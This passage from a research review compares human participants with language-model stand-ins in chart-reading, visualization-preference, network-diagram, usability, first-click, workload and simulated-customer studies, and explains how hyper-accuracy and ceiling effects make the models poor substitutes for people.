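The accurate takeaways were not very humanlike either. GPT-4o cited specific values in 26% of its answers, compared with 6% for people, and combined several kinds of observation in 78%, compared with 34% for people. It most often described individual points, whereas people most often described small trends, such as a sharp rise over a few years. *Write, Rank, or Rate* also reports that the model's takeaways varied less in meaning. A designer reading them would think that people study every chart carefully and report the same findings.

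GPT-4o also failed to reproduce important effects of chart type. Heatmaps led people to notice clusters, which the model almost entirely missed. When given five takeaways and asked which stood out most in a chart, GPT-4o favored large trends for every chart type, whereas people tended to put overall shape first.

GPT-4o came closest to people when it rated how noticeable a given takeaway was. Both gave their highest ratings to small trends and lower ratings to heatmaps. But this method also revealed the least about design. People's ratings did not show the differences between chart types that had appeared in the takeaways they wrote themselves, and GPT-4o's ratings showed differences that people's did not. The researchers used one simple prompt for each method, so a better prompt might improve the results. They still advise asking people to write their own takeaways when a study needs the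 full range of takeaways.

The layout of a single chart type can matter too. *How Aligned are Human Chart Takeaways and LLM Predictions?* (Wang, Hoffswell and colleagues, 2024) used bar charts with different spatial layouts, because earlier research had shown that layout changes what people take away. *Detecting and Understanding Ambiguity in Visualizations with Role-Playing Vision Language Model Interpretations* (Chan, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the findings: people's takeaways were generally more varied than the models', and changes in layout affected the models' takeaways less. If a model draws the same message from one chart with four lines and from four small charts, it cannot help the transit agency choose between them.

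### Newer models

GPT-4V, GPT-4 and GPT-4o are now old models. When Shao and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-4o, its ratings were more consistent than GPT-4V's but agreed with people's about as well overall. The more recent studies below use different tasks from the published experiments, so they do not show whether current models would support more than four of the 17 conclusions.

The most direct recent comparison of preferences is *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference* (Bakshi, Wang and Shahid, 2026). Ten people who often used charts saw 24 pairs of charts. Both charts in a pair presented the same data competently, and people could choose either one or say that they liked them equally. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 Chat, GPT-4V and Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal each judged every pair ten times, with the same options.

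The researchers measured disagreement with entropy, which is

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the share of votes for each option. A unanimous vote has an entropy of 0, and a vote of six to four has an entropy of 0.97 bits. For four of the five models, the typical gap between the people's entropy and the model's was about 0.9 bits, which is nearly the gap between an even split and a unanimous vote. These models were more certain than the people on 21 to 24 of the 24 pairs. A simulated predictor that drew ten votes from the people's estimated split would be more certain on about 11.

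This result shows that ten runs of one model are a poor substitute for ten people. If the agency's riders were split six to four, the model might pick the same chart in all ten runs, and the agency would not learn that many riders preferred the other one. The result doesn't prove that each model is unlike any individual, because a person who faced the same choice ten times would probably be consistent too.

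Phi-4 had the most humanlike spread of votes, apparently because it often failed to recognize the charts. It misidentified the type of chart or failed to name one in 57% of its responses. This problem would have been easy to miss in the vote counts alone.

The models could also consistently disagree with people. For a pair of charts about video game sales, nine of the ten people preferred a stacked area chart to a heatmap. Both Claude models chose the heatmap in all ten runs, GPT-5 Chat in eight and GPT-4V in six. Bakshi and colleagues think the models favored the chart that answered the question most precisely, while people favored the one that was easier to understand. Yet in *Write, Rank, or Rate*, GPT-4o had nearly always ranked heatmaps last, so researchers cannot correct a model's results by assuming that models generally favor heatmaps.

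Newer models were no closer to people overall. On a scale from 0 (identical votes) to 1 (completely different votes), GPT-5 Chat and GPT-4V both scored 0.29. With so few pairs, the uncertainty range for each score is wide, from 0.21 to 0.38, so a moderate improvement could have been missed. *VisPuzzle* (2026) compared model and human judgments of designs that combine several charts. GPT-5.2 agreed with people 60% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 58%. A scoring function built for this purpose agreed 80% of the time, so people's judgments were more predictable than the general models' results suggest.

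Chan and colleagues used still newer models, including versions of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 5, to generate takeaways from the viewpoints of different personas. They describe the personas as "diagnostic probes" rather than substitutes for participants, meant to show designers readings of a chart that they might otherwise overlook. Across 24 charts, about 4% of the statement pairs they compared conflicted. Over two-fifths of those conflicts were factual contradictions rather than differences in emphasis, so some may be the models' errors rather than ambiguities in the chart.

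One of their cases suggests that newer models can respond to a redesign. A chart of US unemployment mentioned the government's 8% benchmark only in its caption, and a new version drew the benchmark as a line. Responses to two general questions did not differ meaningfully between the versions. After seeing this result, the researchers added a question about whether the government had kept its promise on unemployment, and the share of statements that mentioned the benchmark rose from 8 of 16 to 13 of 14. They did not test the two versions with human viewers.

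## What happens to a study when the model reads charts better than people?

When a question about a chart has a correct answer, the share of participants who get it wrong measures how hard the chart is to read. A simulated participant that rarely makes mistakes scores well but leaves researchers with almost no differences in error rate to compare between charts.

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) named this problem in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, which repeated four well-known experiments with OpenAI's models. In the experiments on bargaining, confusing sentences and obedience to authority, the largest model they tried came closest to the human results. In the wisdom of crowds experiment, the larger models matched the human results no better than the smaller ones, and if anything worse.

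The wisdom of crowds is the finding that the middle answer of a group is often closer to the truth than most of its members' answers. In the classic case, Francis Galton collected 787 guesses at the weight of an ox. The median was 9 pounds off, although the middle half of the guesses spanned 74 pounds. Aher and colleagues created 1,500 simulated participants by combining surnames with Mr., Ms. and Mx. They asked these participants ten general-knowledge questions with numerical answers, five of them from a study of 52 people. The prompt said that the participant could not look anything up and should guess if unsure.

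Simulated participants can answer more correctly than the people they stand for, an error Aher and colleagues called the hyper-accuracy distortion. When people were asked for the melting point of aluminum, which is 660 degrees Celsius, their median answer was 240 and the middle half of their answers spanned 532 degrees. With text-davinci-003, a late version of GPT-3, the median was 660 and the middle half of the answers were identical. The same thing happened on all ten questions, including how many chromosomes a dog has (78). ChatGPT did the same, and GPT-4 differed only in rounding the speeds of light and sound. The distortion also appeared outside quizzes, in a story GPT-4 wrote about a five-year-old who works out that driving to the moon would take 3,982 hours.

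They suspected that the cause was alignment training, which uses human feedback to make models more truthful and helpful. The original GPT-3, which lacked this training, gave a median answer of 435 degrees for aluminum, and its answers were widely scattered, as people's were. OpenAI had not published enough about its models to show whether alignment training was the cause. Using a weaker model does not by itself solve the problem, because a model can also be wrong in ways that people are not. The smallest model's median answer for the number of bones in an adult was 10, while people's was 190 and the correct number is 206.

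Giving the model more information about each person does not seem to solve the problem either. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested digital twins, which imitate particular people, and found that they tended to show perfect knowledge where the real participants did not. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) reports that adding people's survey answers and interviews cut most statistical distortions by about half, but did not measurably reduce hyper-rationality, the tendency to respond as a better-informed and more logical person would. Perhaps this is because people describe their opinions and experiences in these self-reports but seldom list what they don't know.

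### How a ceiling hides the better design

Suppose 62% of riders answer correctly with the agency's design A and 78% with design B, while a model scores 98% and 99%. In this invented example, the model's hyper-accuracy reduces the difference between the designs from 16 percentage points to 1.

| | Riders | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with design A | 62% | 98% |
| Correct with design B | 78% | 99% |
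| Difference | 16 points | 1 point |
| Expected errors in 60 answers, A and B | 23 and 13 | about 1 and 1 |
| Answers per design for an 80% chance of detecting the difference | about 125 | about 2,300 |

This is a ceiling effect: nearly every answer in both conditions is correct, so the study can't measure a difference between them. If accuracy with design A is *a*, design B can improve on it by at most 1 − *a*. At 98% accuracy, the largest possible improvement is 2 points, so a 16-point effect could not appear in the model's answers. An agency that relied on the model would conclude that both charts are easy to read and might choose A because it takes less space. About 16 more riders in every hundred would then misread the chart than if the agency had chosen B.

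The model would also mislead an agency that used it only to plan a study with people. The agency would conclude that it needed about 2,300 riders per design, when 125 would be enough, and would probably cancel the study.

A researcher could compare errors instead of correct answers. Design B cuts riders' errors by about 42% and the model's errors by half, so the two effects look similar on that scale. With enough runs, the researcher might hope to estimate the human effect from the model's rare mistakes. This works only if the model makes mistakes for the same reasons people do, and the evidence below suggests it often doesn't.

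Adding random mistakes does not help either. If a researcher changes 29% of the model's correct answers to wrong ones, its accuracy falls to about 70% with both designs, close to the riders' average, but the difference between the designs shrinks to 0.7 points. Riders' mistakes are useful because the design causes some of them, which is not true of random mistakes. Researchers have also told models to play people who read charts badly, which a later section examines.

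### Early models read charts badly

Hyper-accuracy was not a problem for chart studies at first, because GPT-4 read charts worse than the average person. The standard measure of visualization literacy, the ability to read and interpret charts, is the Visualization Literacy Assessment Test (VLAT). Its 53 multiple-choice questions cover 12 kinds of chart and range from reading off one value to judging a trend. In early 2024, Bendeck and Stasko gave the original test to GPT-4 for *An Empirical Evaluation of the GPT-4 Multimodal Language Model* (2024). They asked each question three times and counted it as correct only if all three answers were right. After the test's penalty for guessing, GPT-4 scored 19.67, a little more than one standard deviation below the human average of 28.82 (SD 8.16).

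GPT-4's difficulties only partly resembled people's. It correctly answered 71% of the questions people found easy and 35% of those they found hard. But it could not read Japan's internet speed from a bar chart, which people found easy, and it correctly counted the countries with slower internet than Thailand, which people found harder. It answered four of the five questions about trends correctly, but only three of the 13 that asked for a value.

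The VLAT's charts, questions and answers had been public since 2017, so a model might have learned them in training. For *Do LLMs Have Visualization Literacy?*, Hong, Seto and colleagues (2025) therefore redrew all the charts with new data and made sure every correct answer differed from the original. They asked GPT-4 and Google's Gemini each question 120 times, varying the order of the options. GPT-4 scored higher than the published human results on 14 of the 53 questions, and Gemini did on 15. Each model beat random guessing on only about half of the test.

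Some scores were far below what guessing would give. One statement was that Lenovo's share of the smartphone market was larger than Samsung's. Everyone in the human study judged it correctly from the original chart, but GPT-4 was wrong about the altered chart in all 120 attempts, when guessing would have been right about half the time. It probably answered from prior knowledge of the two companies. Hong and colleagues also ran the test without charts. They had expected the models to do better with charts, but the results did not support this.

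A model's prior knowledge can therefore raise or lower its accuracy. If a study uses real data, the model may answer correctly from its training without reading the chart, and both designs will seem equally clear. If the data contradict what the model learned in training, both designs may seem equally bad. Using the agency's own passenger numbers would avoid much of this problem, if the agency had not published them before the model was trained.

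### Newer models outscore people

Yang and Chen (2025), in *GPT-5 Model Corrected GPT-4V's Chart Reading Errors, Not Prompting*, tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on 107 chart questions chosen because GPT-4V had failed them in every trial. GPT-5 was roughly 20 to 40 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o, depending on the set of questions, and got nearly 80% of the VLAT questions right. Changing the prompt made little difference. One of the questions GPT-5 consistently failed asked for an approximate percentage. GPT-5 answered 24, which was closer to the bar's actual height than the 25 in the answer key.

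By 2026 the leading models had overtaken people on this test. In *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) made another modified VLAT and again asked each question 120 times. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 79.9% correctly, GPT-5.2 Pro 91.1% and Gemini 3 Flash 93.7%. People had answered about two-thirds of the original questions correctly. Seto and colleagues counted a model as better than people on a question if it led by more than 5 percentage points or had a perfect score. By that measure, Claude did better on 40 of the 53 questions, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini each did better on 47.

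The human and model scores are only roughly comparable. The models saw new charts with new data, while the human scores come from the original test, and nobody has shown that the two versions are equally hard. The original test also let people skip questions, whereas the prompt told the models to guess if unsure. But Claude's score is probably too low, because it often discussed every option instead of giving just a letter, and the scoring program could then mark a correct answer as wrong. GPT-5.2 and Gemini lead people by about 25 points on average, so a fairer comparison probably still wouldn't put people ahead.

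The ceiling effect is strongest on questions a model always answered correctly, because its accuracy could not rise if a researcher made the chart clearer. GPT-5.2 had 41 such questions out of 53, Gemini had 34 and Claude had 29.

### Where the mistakes fall

A model can score high overall and still fail completely on questions that people find easy. Seto and colleagues found both extremes in their results for individual questions.

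| Task | People | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a value from a line chart | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Read a value from a stacked bar chart | 38% | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| Find the lowest point in an area chart | 44% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Find when one layer of a stacked area chart was largest | 97% | 0% | 0% | 35% |
| Read one person's weight from a scatterplot | 85% | 0% | 33% | 7% |
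| Compare two regions on a shaded map | 92% | 96% | 1% | 100% |

The first two rows are close to a real example of the ceiling effect. A stacked bar chart puts several amounts in one bar, so most segments don't start at zero and a reader has to subtract to find their values. People's accuracy was 57 points lower with the stacked bar chart than with the line chart, while GPT-5.2's was 5 points lower and Gemini's was no lower. The two charts showed different data, so this is not a controlled comparison of designs. Still, a designer who relied on Gemini would miss a problem that most human readers had.

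The stacked area chart has the opposite problem. Nearly everyone could find when the layer was largest, but GPT-5.2 was wrong in all 120 attempts. Guessing would have been right about a quarter of the time, so the model must have been making a systematic mistake. A simulated study would have made the chart look ineffective for this task, even though it worked well for people. Claude's zeros are harder to interpret because of the scoring problem.

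These failures undermine the idea that researchers can use a model's rare errors to estimate how designs affect people. Most of GPT-5.2's mistakes came from a handful of questions, including some that people found very easy. If its error rate differs between two designs, the cause could therefore be a weakness of the model rather than the part of the design that confuses people. The choice of model could also decide which design looked worse, because the models had different weaknesses. GPT-5.2 almost always failed the map question, which the other two almost always got right.

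Reading a chart accurately is also different from judging whether it is honest. Seto and colleagues showed the models 2,855 misleading charts and asked them to identify the misleading features, such as an inappropriate scale or selective data, from a list of definitions. All three models did poorly overall. They also received 285 corrected charts with no misleading features, but Gemini reported 625, more than two per chart, while GPT-5.2 reported 418 and Claude 250. Claude, which had the lowest literacy score, was the best at finding the features that were really there.

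No people took this test, so the results do not show whether the models do better or worse than people. But they do weaken the case for using a model as a critic merely because it reads charts well. A model that spotted every trick would not be a good simulated participant in a study of deception, because the researcher wants to know how many people the chart fools.

### Judging network diagrams

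In *Exploring MLLMs Perception of Network Visualization Principles*, Miller, Wallinger and colleagues (2025) had models repeat an experiment by Mooney and colleagues on network diagrams, which use dots for things and lines for the connections between them. A diagram of a transit network, for example, might have a dot for each station and a line for each direct connection.

The experiment was about stress, which measures how badly the distances on the page reflect the distances in the network. If a rider must pass through station B to get from A to C, then A and C are two connections apart and should appear farther from each other than A and B do. Drawing A and C close together raises the stress. The version in this experiment is

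stress = √( Σ (‖*X*ᵢ − *X*ⱼ‖ − *d̂*ᵢⱼ)² / Σ ‖*X*ᵢ − *X*ⱼ‖² ),

where both sums run over all pairs of dots, and ‖*X*ᵢ − *X*ⱼ‖ is the distance on the page between dots *i* and *j*. The target distance *d̂*ᵢⱼ comes from a fitting procedure. It stays as close as possible to the distances on the page, but it may never decrease as the number of connections between two dots grows. A drawing with no stress already follows that rule for every pair.

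Participants saw two drawings of the same network and said which had lower stress, or that the two were equal. Untrained novices received illustrated definitions and answered nine practice questions without feedback. Trained novices received the same material, with feedback on each answer. Experts got only a two-sentence instruction. Miller and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 matching information. The trained version of the prompt included nine solved examples, and the expert version told the model that it was an expert. Each model then judged 216 new pairs in each condition.

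| Condition | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 67% | 74.5% | 81.5% | 78.2% |
| Trained | 75.3% | 77.3% | 81.5% | 78.7% |
| Expert | 77.2% | 69.9% | 67.6% | 54.2% |

All three models did better than the untrained people but worse than the experts who had the same brief instruction. With training, only Gemini's lead over people was statistically significant. Human experts need little explanation because they already know the subject. Telling a model that it is an expert evidently helped it less than giving it a definition of stress. The models may have taken "stress" in its everyday sense, since their explanations in the expert condition often mentioned "visual stress".

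The table also shows how a simulated study could have missed one of the original findings. Feedback raised people's accuracy by about 8 points, a statistically significant improvement. The solved examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 2.8 points, Qwen's by half a point and Gemini's not at all. None of the models was near 100%, so a ceiling effect cannot fully explain these small gains. The definitions alone had apparently given the models most of what people learned from practice. A researcher who used these models to decide whether participants needed training would probably have dropped the training.

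### The same total from different errors

Miller and colleagues then wrote a prompt to get the best performance from the models. It explained how to judge stress by eye from the spacing of the dots, the lengths of the lines and the number of crossings. It also gave steps to follow and solved examples. With this prompt, the models' overall accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of human experts.

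The totals don't show how much accuracy depended on whether the drawings had equal stress. GPT-4o and Gemini were about 10 points more accurate than the experts when one drawing had lower stress. When the stress was equal, people were right about half the time, but the two models almost never were because they seldom chose "same".

A rough calculation shows how such different errors can give similar totals. One pair in nine in the human experiment had equal stress. If *e* is accuracy on those pairs and *u* is accuracy on the rest, total accuracy is (*e* + 8*u*)/9. An expert with *e* = 50% and *u* = 81% scores about 78% overall. A model with *e* = 0% and *u* = 91% scores about 81%, because equal pairs are rare and it is more accurate on the rest. If half the pairs had equal stress, the expert would score about 66% and the model about 46%.

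If the agency compared two maps that riders would find equally good, the model would usually pick one as better, and the agency might spend money on a redesign that made no difference. Qwen erred the other way when it had only the brief instruction. It recognized 72% of the equal pairs but got only 54% right overall.

People and models may have used the answer "same" differently. Mooney and colleagues suspected that people chose it when they were unsure. The supposedly equal drawings differed by up to a thousandth on the stress scale, so a model might interpret "same" too literally and avoid it. Miller and colleagues looked for evidence that the models were detecting these differences and found none.

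Like people, the models explained their choices by mentioning evenly spaced dots, lines of similar length and few crossings. But when Miller and colleagues compared the explanations from the expert condition with measurements of the drawings, the explanations matched the measurements only slightly more often than they would by chance. A humanlike explanation is therefore weak evidence that a model chose the way people do.

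### Better workers are not better participants

Miller and colleagues advise against replacing people in evaluation studies. Their results depended on how much instruction the models received, and a model outperforming experts is weak evidence of whether ordinary users can read a diagram. They cite *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2023) as further evidence that models can outperform study participants, but that paper measured something else.

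Ziems and colleagues tested 13 language models on 25 sets of tasks from the social sciences. Most of the tasks involved labeling text, for example by identifying the emotion in a post or the political leaning of an article. The rest involved writing explanations, such as why a claim was misinformation. The models generally did worse at labeling than smaller programs trained for each task. The researchers calculated the models' agreement with the reference labels for 17 labeling tasks, and it was poor in five of them. The explanations were more successful, and experts often judged them better than those written by paid crowdworkers.

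The crowdworkers in the comparison by Ziems and colleagues were hired, like research assistants, to produce good labels and explanations, so a model that does this more accurately is better at the job. In a user study, however, researchers need to see what people get wrong. No one in the comparison read a chart, used an interface or took part in an experiment, so it supports using models to sort participants' comments but is not evidence about how models behave as simulated participants. Aher's quiz and the newer VLAT results give much better support for the claim that models can be too accurate for that role.

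### What an over-accurate model can do in a pilot

Miller and colleagues do see a use for models in pilots, where they could give quick feedback and reveal ceiling effects and their opposite, floor effects, in which nearly everyone fails in both conditions. They note that a simulated pilot might have exposed the ambiguity of "same" in their own experiment. Hazra and colleagues similarly argue that an unclear question is a fault whether a person or a model misreads it.

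Testing a task for floor and ceiling effects requires knowing how often people get it right. When a model scores 99%, the task may be too easy for people, or the model may simply be much better at it. On the VLAT, GPT-5.2 and Gemini almost always read the stacked bar chart correctly, while only 38% of people did. Researchers who saw the models' scores first might have replaced that question with a harder one that hardly anyone could answer. The stacked area question would have looked impossible from the models' scores, although 97% of people got it right.

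Testing a few real participants is a more reliable way to check for a ceiling. If riders' true accuracy on a question is 70%, the chance that 15 of them will all answer it correctly is about 0.5%. The agency could test 15 people in an afternoon, before deciding how many more to recruit.

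## Do simulated users have the same trouble with interfaces as real users?

In a usability test, people attempt tasks with a product while researchers watch where they go wrong. The main goal is to identify usability problems, according to DePaul University's *Usability testing goals*. Suppose the transit agency has a trip-planning app and asks people to save a route for later. If everyone presses the right button immediately, the agency learns that the task is easy but not what to fix elsewhere. It learns more from someone who opens three wrong menus and gives up.

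Usability tests are often small. Five to eight people per user group is common, and IEEE's *Usability Testing* cites research by Nielsen and Landauer suggesting that this many people will run into most of the problems. If each user has a probability *p* of running into a problem, the chance that at least one of *n* users does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a menu confuses 30% of users, a test with five people has about an 83% chance of revealing the problem. If a model has trouble with the same menu in only 1% of runs, five runs have a 5% chance of revealing it, and even 100 runs have only a 63% chance. If the model never has trouble with the menu, more runs won't help.

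### Walking through two apps

A cognitive walkthrough checks whether newcomers can work out how to use an interface. An expert or an ordinary user attempts a task screen by screen and says aloud what they would press and why. In *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough*, Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh (2025) had GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro do this with screenshots of a language-learning app and a trip-booking app. Ten people did the same, five for each app. Most were aged 18 to 23, and none had used the apps before.

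Each app had six tasks, such as finding a podcast about German or changing the currency from dollars to euros. The researchers looked for likely trouble spots and built the tasks around them. GPT-4 went through each app five times and Gemini three times, for 16 runs in all.

| | People | GPT-4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 88.2% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Average steps per completed task | 10.4 | 7.6 | 7.5 |
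| Divergence from the correct paths (0 = none) | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The completion rates are close, but the models revealed fewer of the potential failure points that a walkthrough is meant to find. The researchers identified these points from signs of confusion or uncertainty in what evaluators said. The ten people revealed ten, while the 16 model runs together revealed three. A team that compared only completion rates might miss this difference and accept the models as stand-ins.

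People wandered partly out of curiosity. One participant looking for the podcast thought that "live", "review" and "explore" all sounded plausible, and tried each in turn. The model also considered several options, but went straight to "explore", which was correct. People also misremembered where things were. One looked for the weekly goal under "learning plan" because she thought she had seen it there during an earlier task, but it was under the profile icon. The model had a complete record of every screen it had visited, so it did not make this mistake.

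Even when the model identified competing options, it seldom described the choice as difficult. A participant looking for a lesson on food and drink hesitated between the courses and a section called "everyday conversation", and said she didn't know what to do. The model identified the same two options and chose the courses as the more likely place.

The prompt may explain some of this difference. With an early, simpler prompt, the model moved around almost at random and even pressed an advertisement. Zhong and colleagues then told it to list the plausible next steps, rate them and choose one. They acknowledge that this may have made the model less inclined to explore. Going back to the simpler prompt would not help much, because designers need to know why people get lost, which random presses don't show.

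### Predicting failures instead of having them

In a follow-up, Zhong and colleagues had the models rate each screen of an app as not at all, slightly or very confusing as they went through it, rather than waiting for them to get lost. The researchers had also requested comments on confusing screens in the first prompt, but the required answer format had no place for them.

In all six runs, three with each model, the screens the model flagged were significantly more likely to have confused people, with odds ratios from 2.2 to 7.5. An odds ratio compares odds rather than probabilities, so it can make an effect seem larger than it is. If 10% of unflagged screens confused people (odds of 1 to 9), an odds ratio of 6 would mean that 40% of flagged screens did (odds of 6 to 9). A designer would find such flags useful, although 60% of them would be false alarms.

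The models needed to follow the whole task to predict people's confusion well. When they were shown the same screens one at a time, without the steps that led there, only two of six runs predicted it significantly. In one case, a model flagged a city-selection page because the page gave no hint of how to find outdoor day trips. A model that had gone through the task correctly treated choosing the city as just the current step.

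A model role-playing a user reveals a problem only if it makes a mistake itself, so a more capable model may reveal fewer problems. A model asked to predict users' mistakes can draw on what its training text contains about how people misread menus, even if it would choose the right button itself. These predictions are expert criticism, so the agency would still have to watch people to learn how many get stuck and what they try next.

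Training also makes many models poor at imitating users who get lost. *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces* explains that most models that operate computers are trained to complete tasks. The researchers instead trained three such models to judge usability. They had a coding program make 879 working imitations of popular websites and 1,707 versions with deliberate faults, such as missing feedback or no way to undo an action. The models learned to score the faulty versions lower.

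This training improved the models' ability to tell better sites from worse ones by 22.6% on a standard measure. But the deliberate faults were an imperfect guide to usability. When three of the researchers inspected a sample without knowing which sites had faults, all three judged the faulty version less usable in only 75% of cases.

### Where people click first

A first-click test is simpler than a walkthrough. Participants see a picture of an interface, read a task and click where they would start. According to *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), earlier simulations of website users mostly had the model read a page's code instead of looking at the page, and covered shopping on a single site. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) tested a much wider range of designs in *What Would GPT Click*, repeating 12 first-click studies that organizations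 had run for their own purposes, with 3,431 people and 45 tasks in fields such as healthcare, public administration and transportation.

GPT-4.1 was given the same pictures but chose from a list of labeled areas, because it could not give accurate screen positions. In the main setup, it was given a single prompt describing the whole sample of participants and had to estimate how many of them would click each area. The resulting distribution differed significantly from people's in 53% of the tasks.

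A study with more participants might also have detected differences in some of the other 47% of tasks. The area clicked most often was the same for GPT-4.1 and people in 71% of the tasks. This might be enough to identify the most likely starting point, but usability researchers also need to know where other users click. People clicked an average of 9.0 different areas per task, compared with 5.4 for the simulated participants.

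In most pictures, GPT-4.1 put nearly all the clicks on one area whose label had some connection with the task. It left out the clicks of people who misread a similar label, expected a banner to be clickable, or went to the contact page when they couldn't find what they needed. It also put clicks on search boxes and social media buttons that people had ignored.

Kuric and colleagues interpret the concentration on one area as a form of the hyper-accuracy distortion, but this fits only part of the evidence, because the favored area was not always correct. The design looks clearer than it is if the favored area is correct, but the agency may try to fix a problem its riders don't have if the area is wrong.

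Changing the settings made little difference. With its reasoning mode on, GPT-5.2 spread its clicks over slightly more areas but was no better on the other measures of how well its clicks matched those of real users. Lowering the temperature, restricting the model to more likely words, or removing the specific details about the participants had no significant effect on the click results.

The results became much worse when the model played each participant separately. Almost all the simulated people clicked the same area, and the distribution of clicks differed significantly from that of real people in 96% of the tasks. This fits with the walkthrough results, because asking the model how a whole group would click is closer to prediction than to role-playing. But the predictions were still wrong too often for the agency to rely on them.

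The participants had also answered follow-up questions, and the model's most common answer matched theirs on only half of the multiple-choice and rating questions. It overestimated how many people had noticed certain information, and its ratings were moderately positive almost regardless of the question. In one task that mentioned family plans, some simulated participants praised the page as "family-friendly", although the page had nothing to do with families.

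All three researchers work for UXtweak, which sells user-research tools and could lose business if simulated participants replaced real ones. The studies came from UXtweak's customers and are confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis. The researchers also conclude that language models can't be relied on to predict more complex behavior, which is a broad claim to base on two OpenAI models.

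### How demanding a task feels

People can complete a task without a wrong click and still find it exhausting. In the workload study described earlier, Kuo and colleagues tested a model's forecasts of people's workload ratings for shopping on a website, writing an email from an attached document, and questioning a chatbot to solve a mystery. The model either estimated a person's workload as an AI or answered as if it were that person, and it either read the task materials or did the task itself.

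Asking a model to imagine being a person doing the task gave the highest correlation with human ratings for all three tasks, reaching 0.83 for the chatbot. Role-playing did better here than in the walkthroughs. But each correlation combined nine versions of a task with six aspects of workload, so a model could score fairly well just by rating email writing as more demanding mentally than physically, even if it couldn't tell which design was better.

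Despite the correlation, the model's ratings also had large errors in level and spread. People rated the plain email task at 288 out of 600 on average, while the setup that correlated best with people's ratings gave it 57. The standard errors imply that people's total ratings had a standard deviation of about 140 points, compared with about 10 for the model's. Kuo and colleagues reduced the errors in level by rescaling the model's ratings to fit the human ones, which a team can do only if it already has human ratings.

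All four setups correctly rated the harder versions of each task above the plain one, but they all reversed the order of the two harder versions of the email and website tasks, as noted earlier. On the website, the model had overlooked the hidden item names, which may explain why it underrated the poor layout. The researchers therefore suggest using forecasts to compare a website before and after a change, but not to choose between two changes. They present the method as a way to improve designs before a user study, not as a replacement for the study.

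### A benefit that people did not show

Differences between simulated and real users can change a study's conclusion. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) tested software that learns how a person likes summaries to be written. Users received summaries of Wikipedia articles and edited any that didn't suit an assigned audience, such as young children or busy managers. One version learned from the user's last five edits, another kept a written list of their preferences, and a third learned nothing. The less the user had to change, the better the software seemed to work.

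With GPT-4o as the user, both versions of the software that learned beat the third after a single summary, then stopped improving. Gröner and Chiou then ran a shorter study with people and concluded that learning did not help enough to justify the extra computation. Summaries improved significantly for people whose software kept a list, but Gröner and Chiou did not trust this result because those eight participants had mostly deleted sentences.

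The simulated users were easier for the software to learn from. GPT-4o revised thoroughly and consistently, whereas people often cut a few sentences and moved on. Summaries for children averaged 157 tokens (words or parts of words) after GPT-4o edited them and 88 after people did. GPT-4o also wrote the original summaries, so in the simulation the software only had to learn a style that its own model would produce. With people, the software could record that a user had shortened a summary considerably and still fail to make the next one shorter.

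The human study is too weak to show that learning never helps. Only 30 of the 76 people recruited remained in the analysis, in groups of 8 to 13. The researchers excluded 16 people for leaving the first summary unchanged, although some real users would probably do the same. Looser exclusion rules led to the same conclusions. The comparison is still a warning that simulated users can make software look useful when there is no good evidence that it helps people.

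### Customers who are too easy to serve

A much larger comparison found a similar problem in conversations with customer service software. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests to an airline or online store. A language model normally plays the customer, but the researchers had 451 people do it in 165 tasks, then compared them with 31 models that talked to the same agent.

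The simulated customers were more cooperative than real ones and more like one another. GPT-4o used polite expressions in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. Only 1% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% for people. In one request to return an air purifier, a person asked for identification typed just a name and postal code, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences and finished in three turns. When the agent looked up the wrong flight reservation, a person bluntly repeated that it was wrong, while GPT-4o apologized and let the agent add bags to the wrong reservation.

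The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people. If the agency tested a trip-planning chatbot this way, the simulated riders might supply a stop, a destination and a departure time at once, and the agency would not find out whether the chatbot could help a real rider who typed only "bus to hospital".

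People and models also filled in a survey about the agent. GPT-5.1, which the researchers examined most closely, rated the agent as more humanlike than people did, by more than half the length of the scale. It also gave higher overall ratings, but was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. A team that relied on its ratings would overestimate how much people liked the agent and slightly underestimate how often it worked.

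Zhou and colleagues combined the measures of behavior, task success and ratings into a score from 0 to 100. The best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably more humanlike. The researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and push back. These instructions brought its politeness closer to the human level but made it express uncertainty about twice as often as people did, and its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

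The human conversations may have been tidier than those of actual customers. The researchers kept only those that GPT-5 judged to be well acted. In a check of 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected six of the 40 that a researcher would have accepted. The participants were also playing assigned customers, so they had no flight or refund of their own at stake.

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) avoids that last problem by using 2,790 real sales conversations with known outcomes. After a sales pitch, simulated customers were still deliberating 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real customers. The simulation was least accurate for customers who decided not to buy, so a company using it to improve a sales chatbot would learn least about those customers.

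## Can a persona make a model answer like a particular kind of person?

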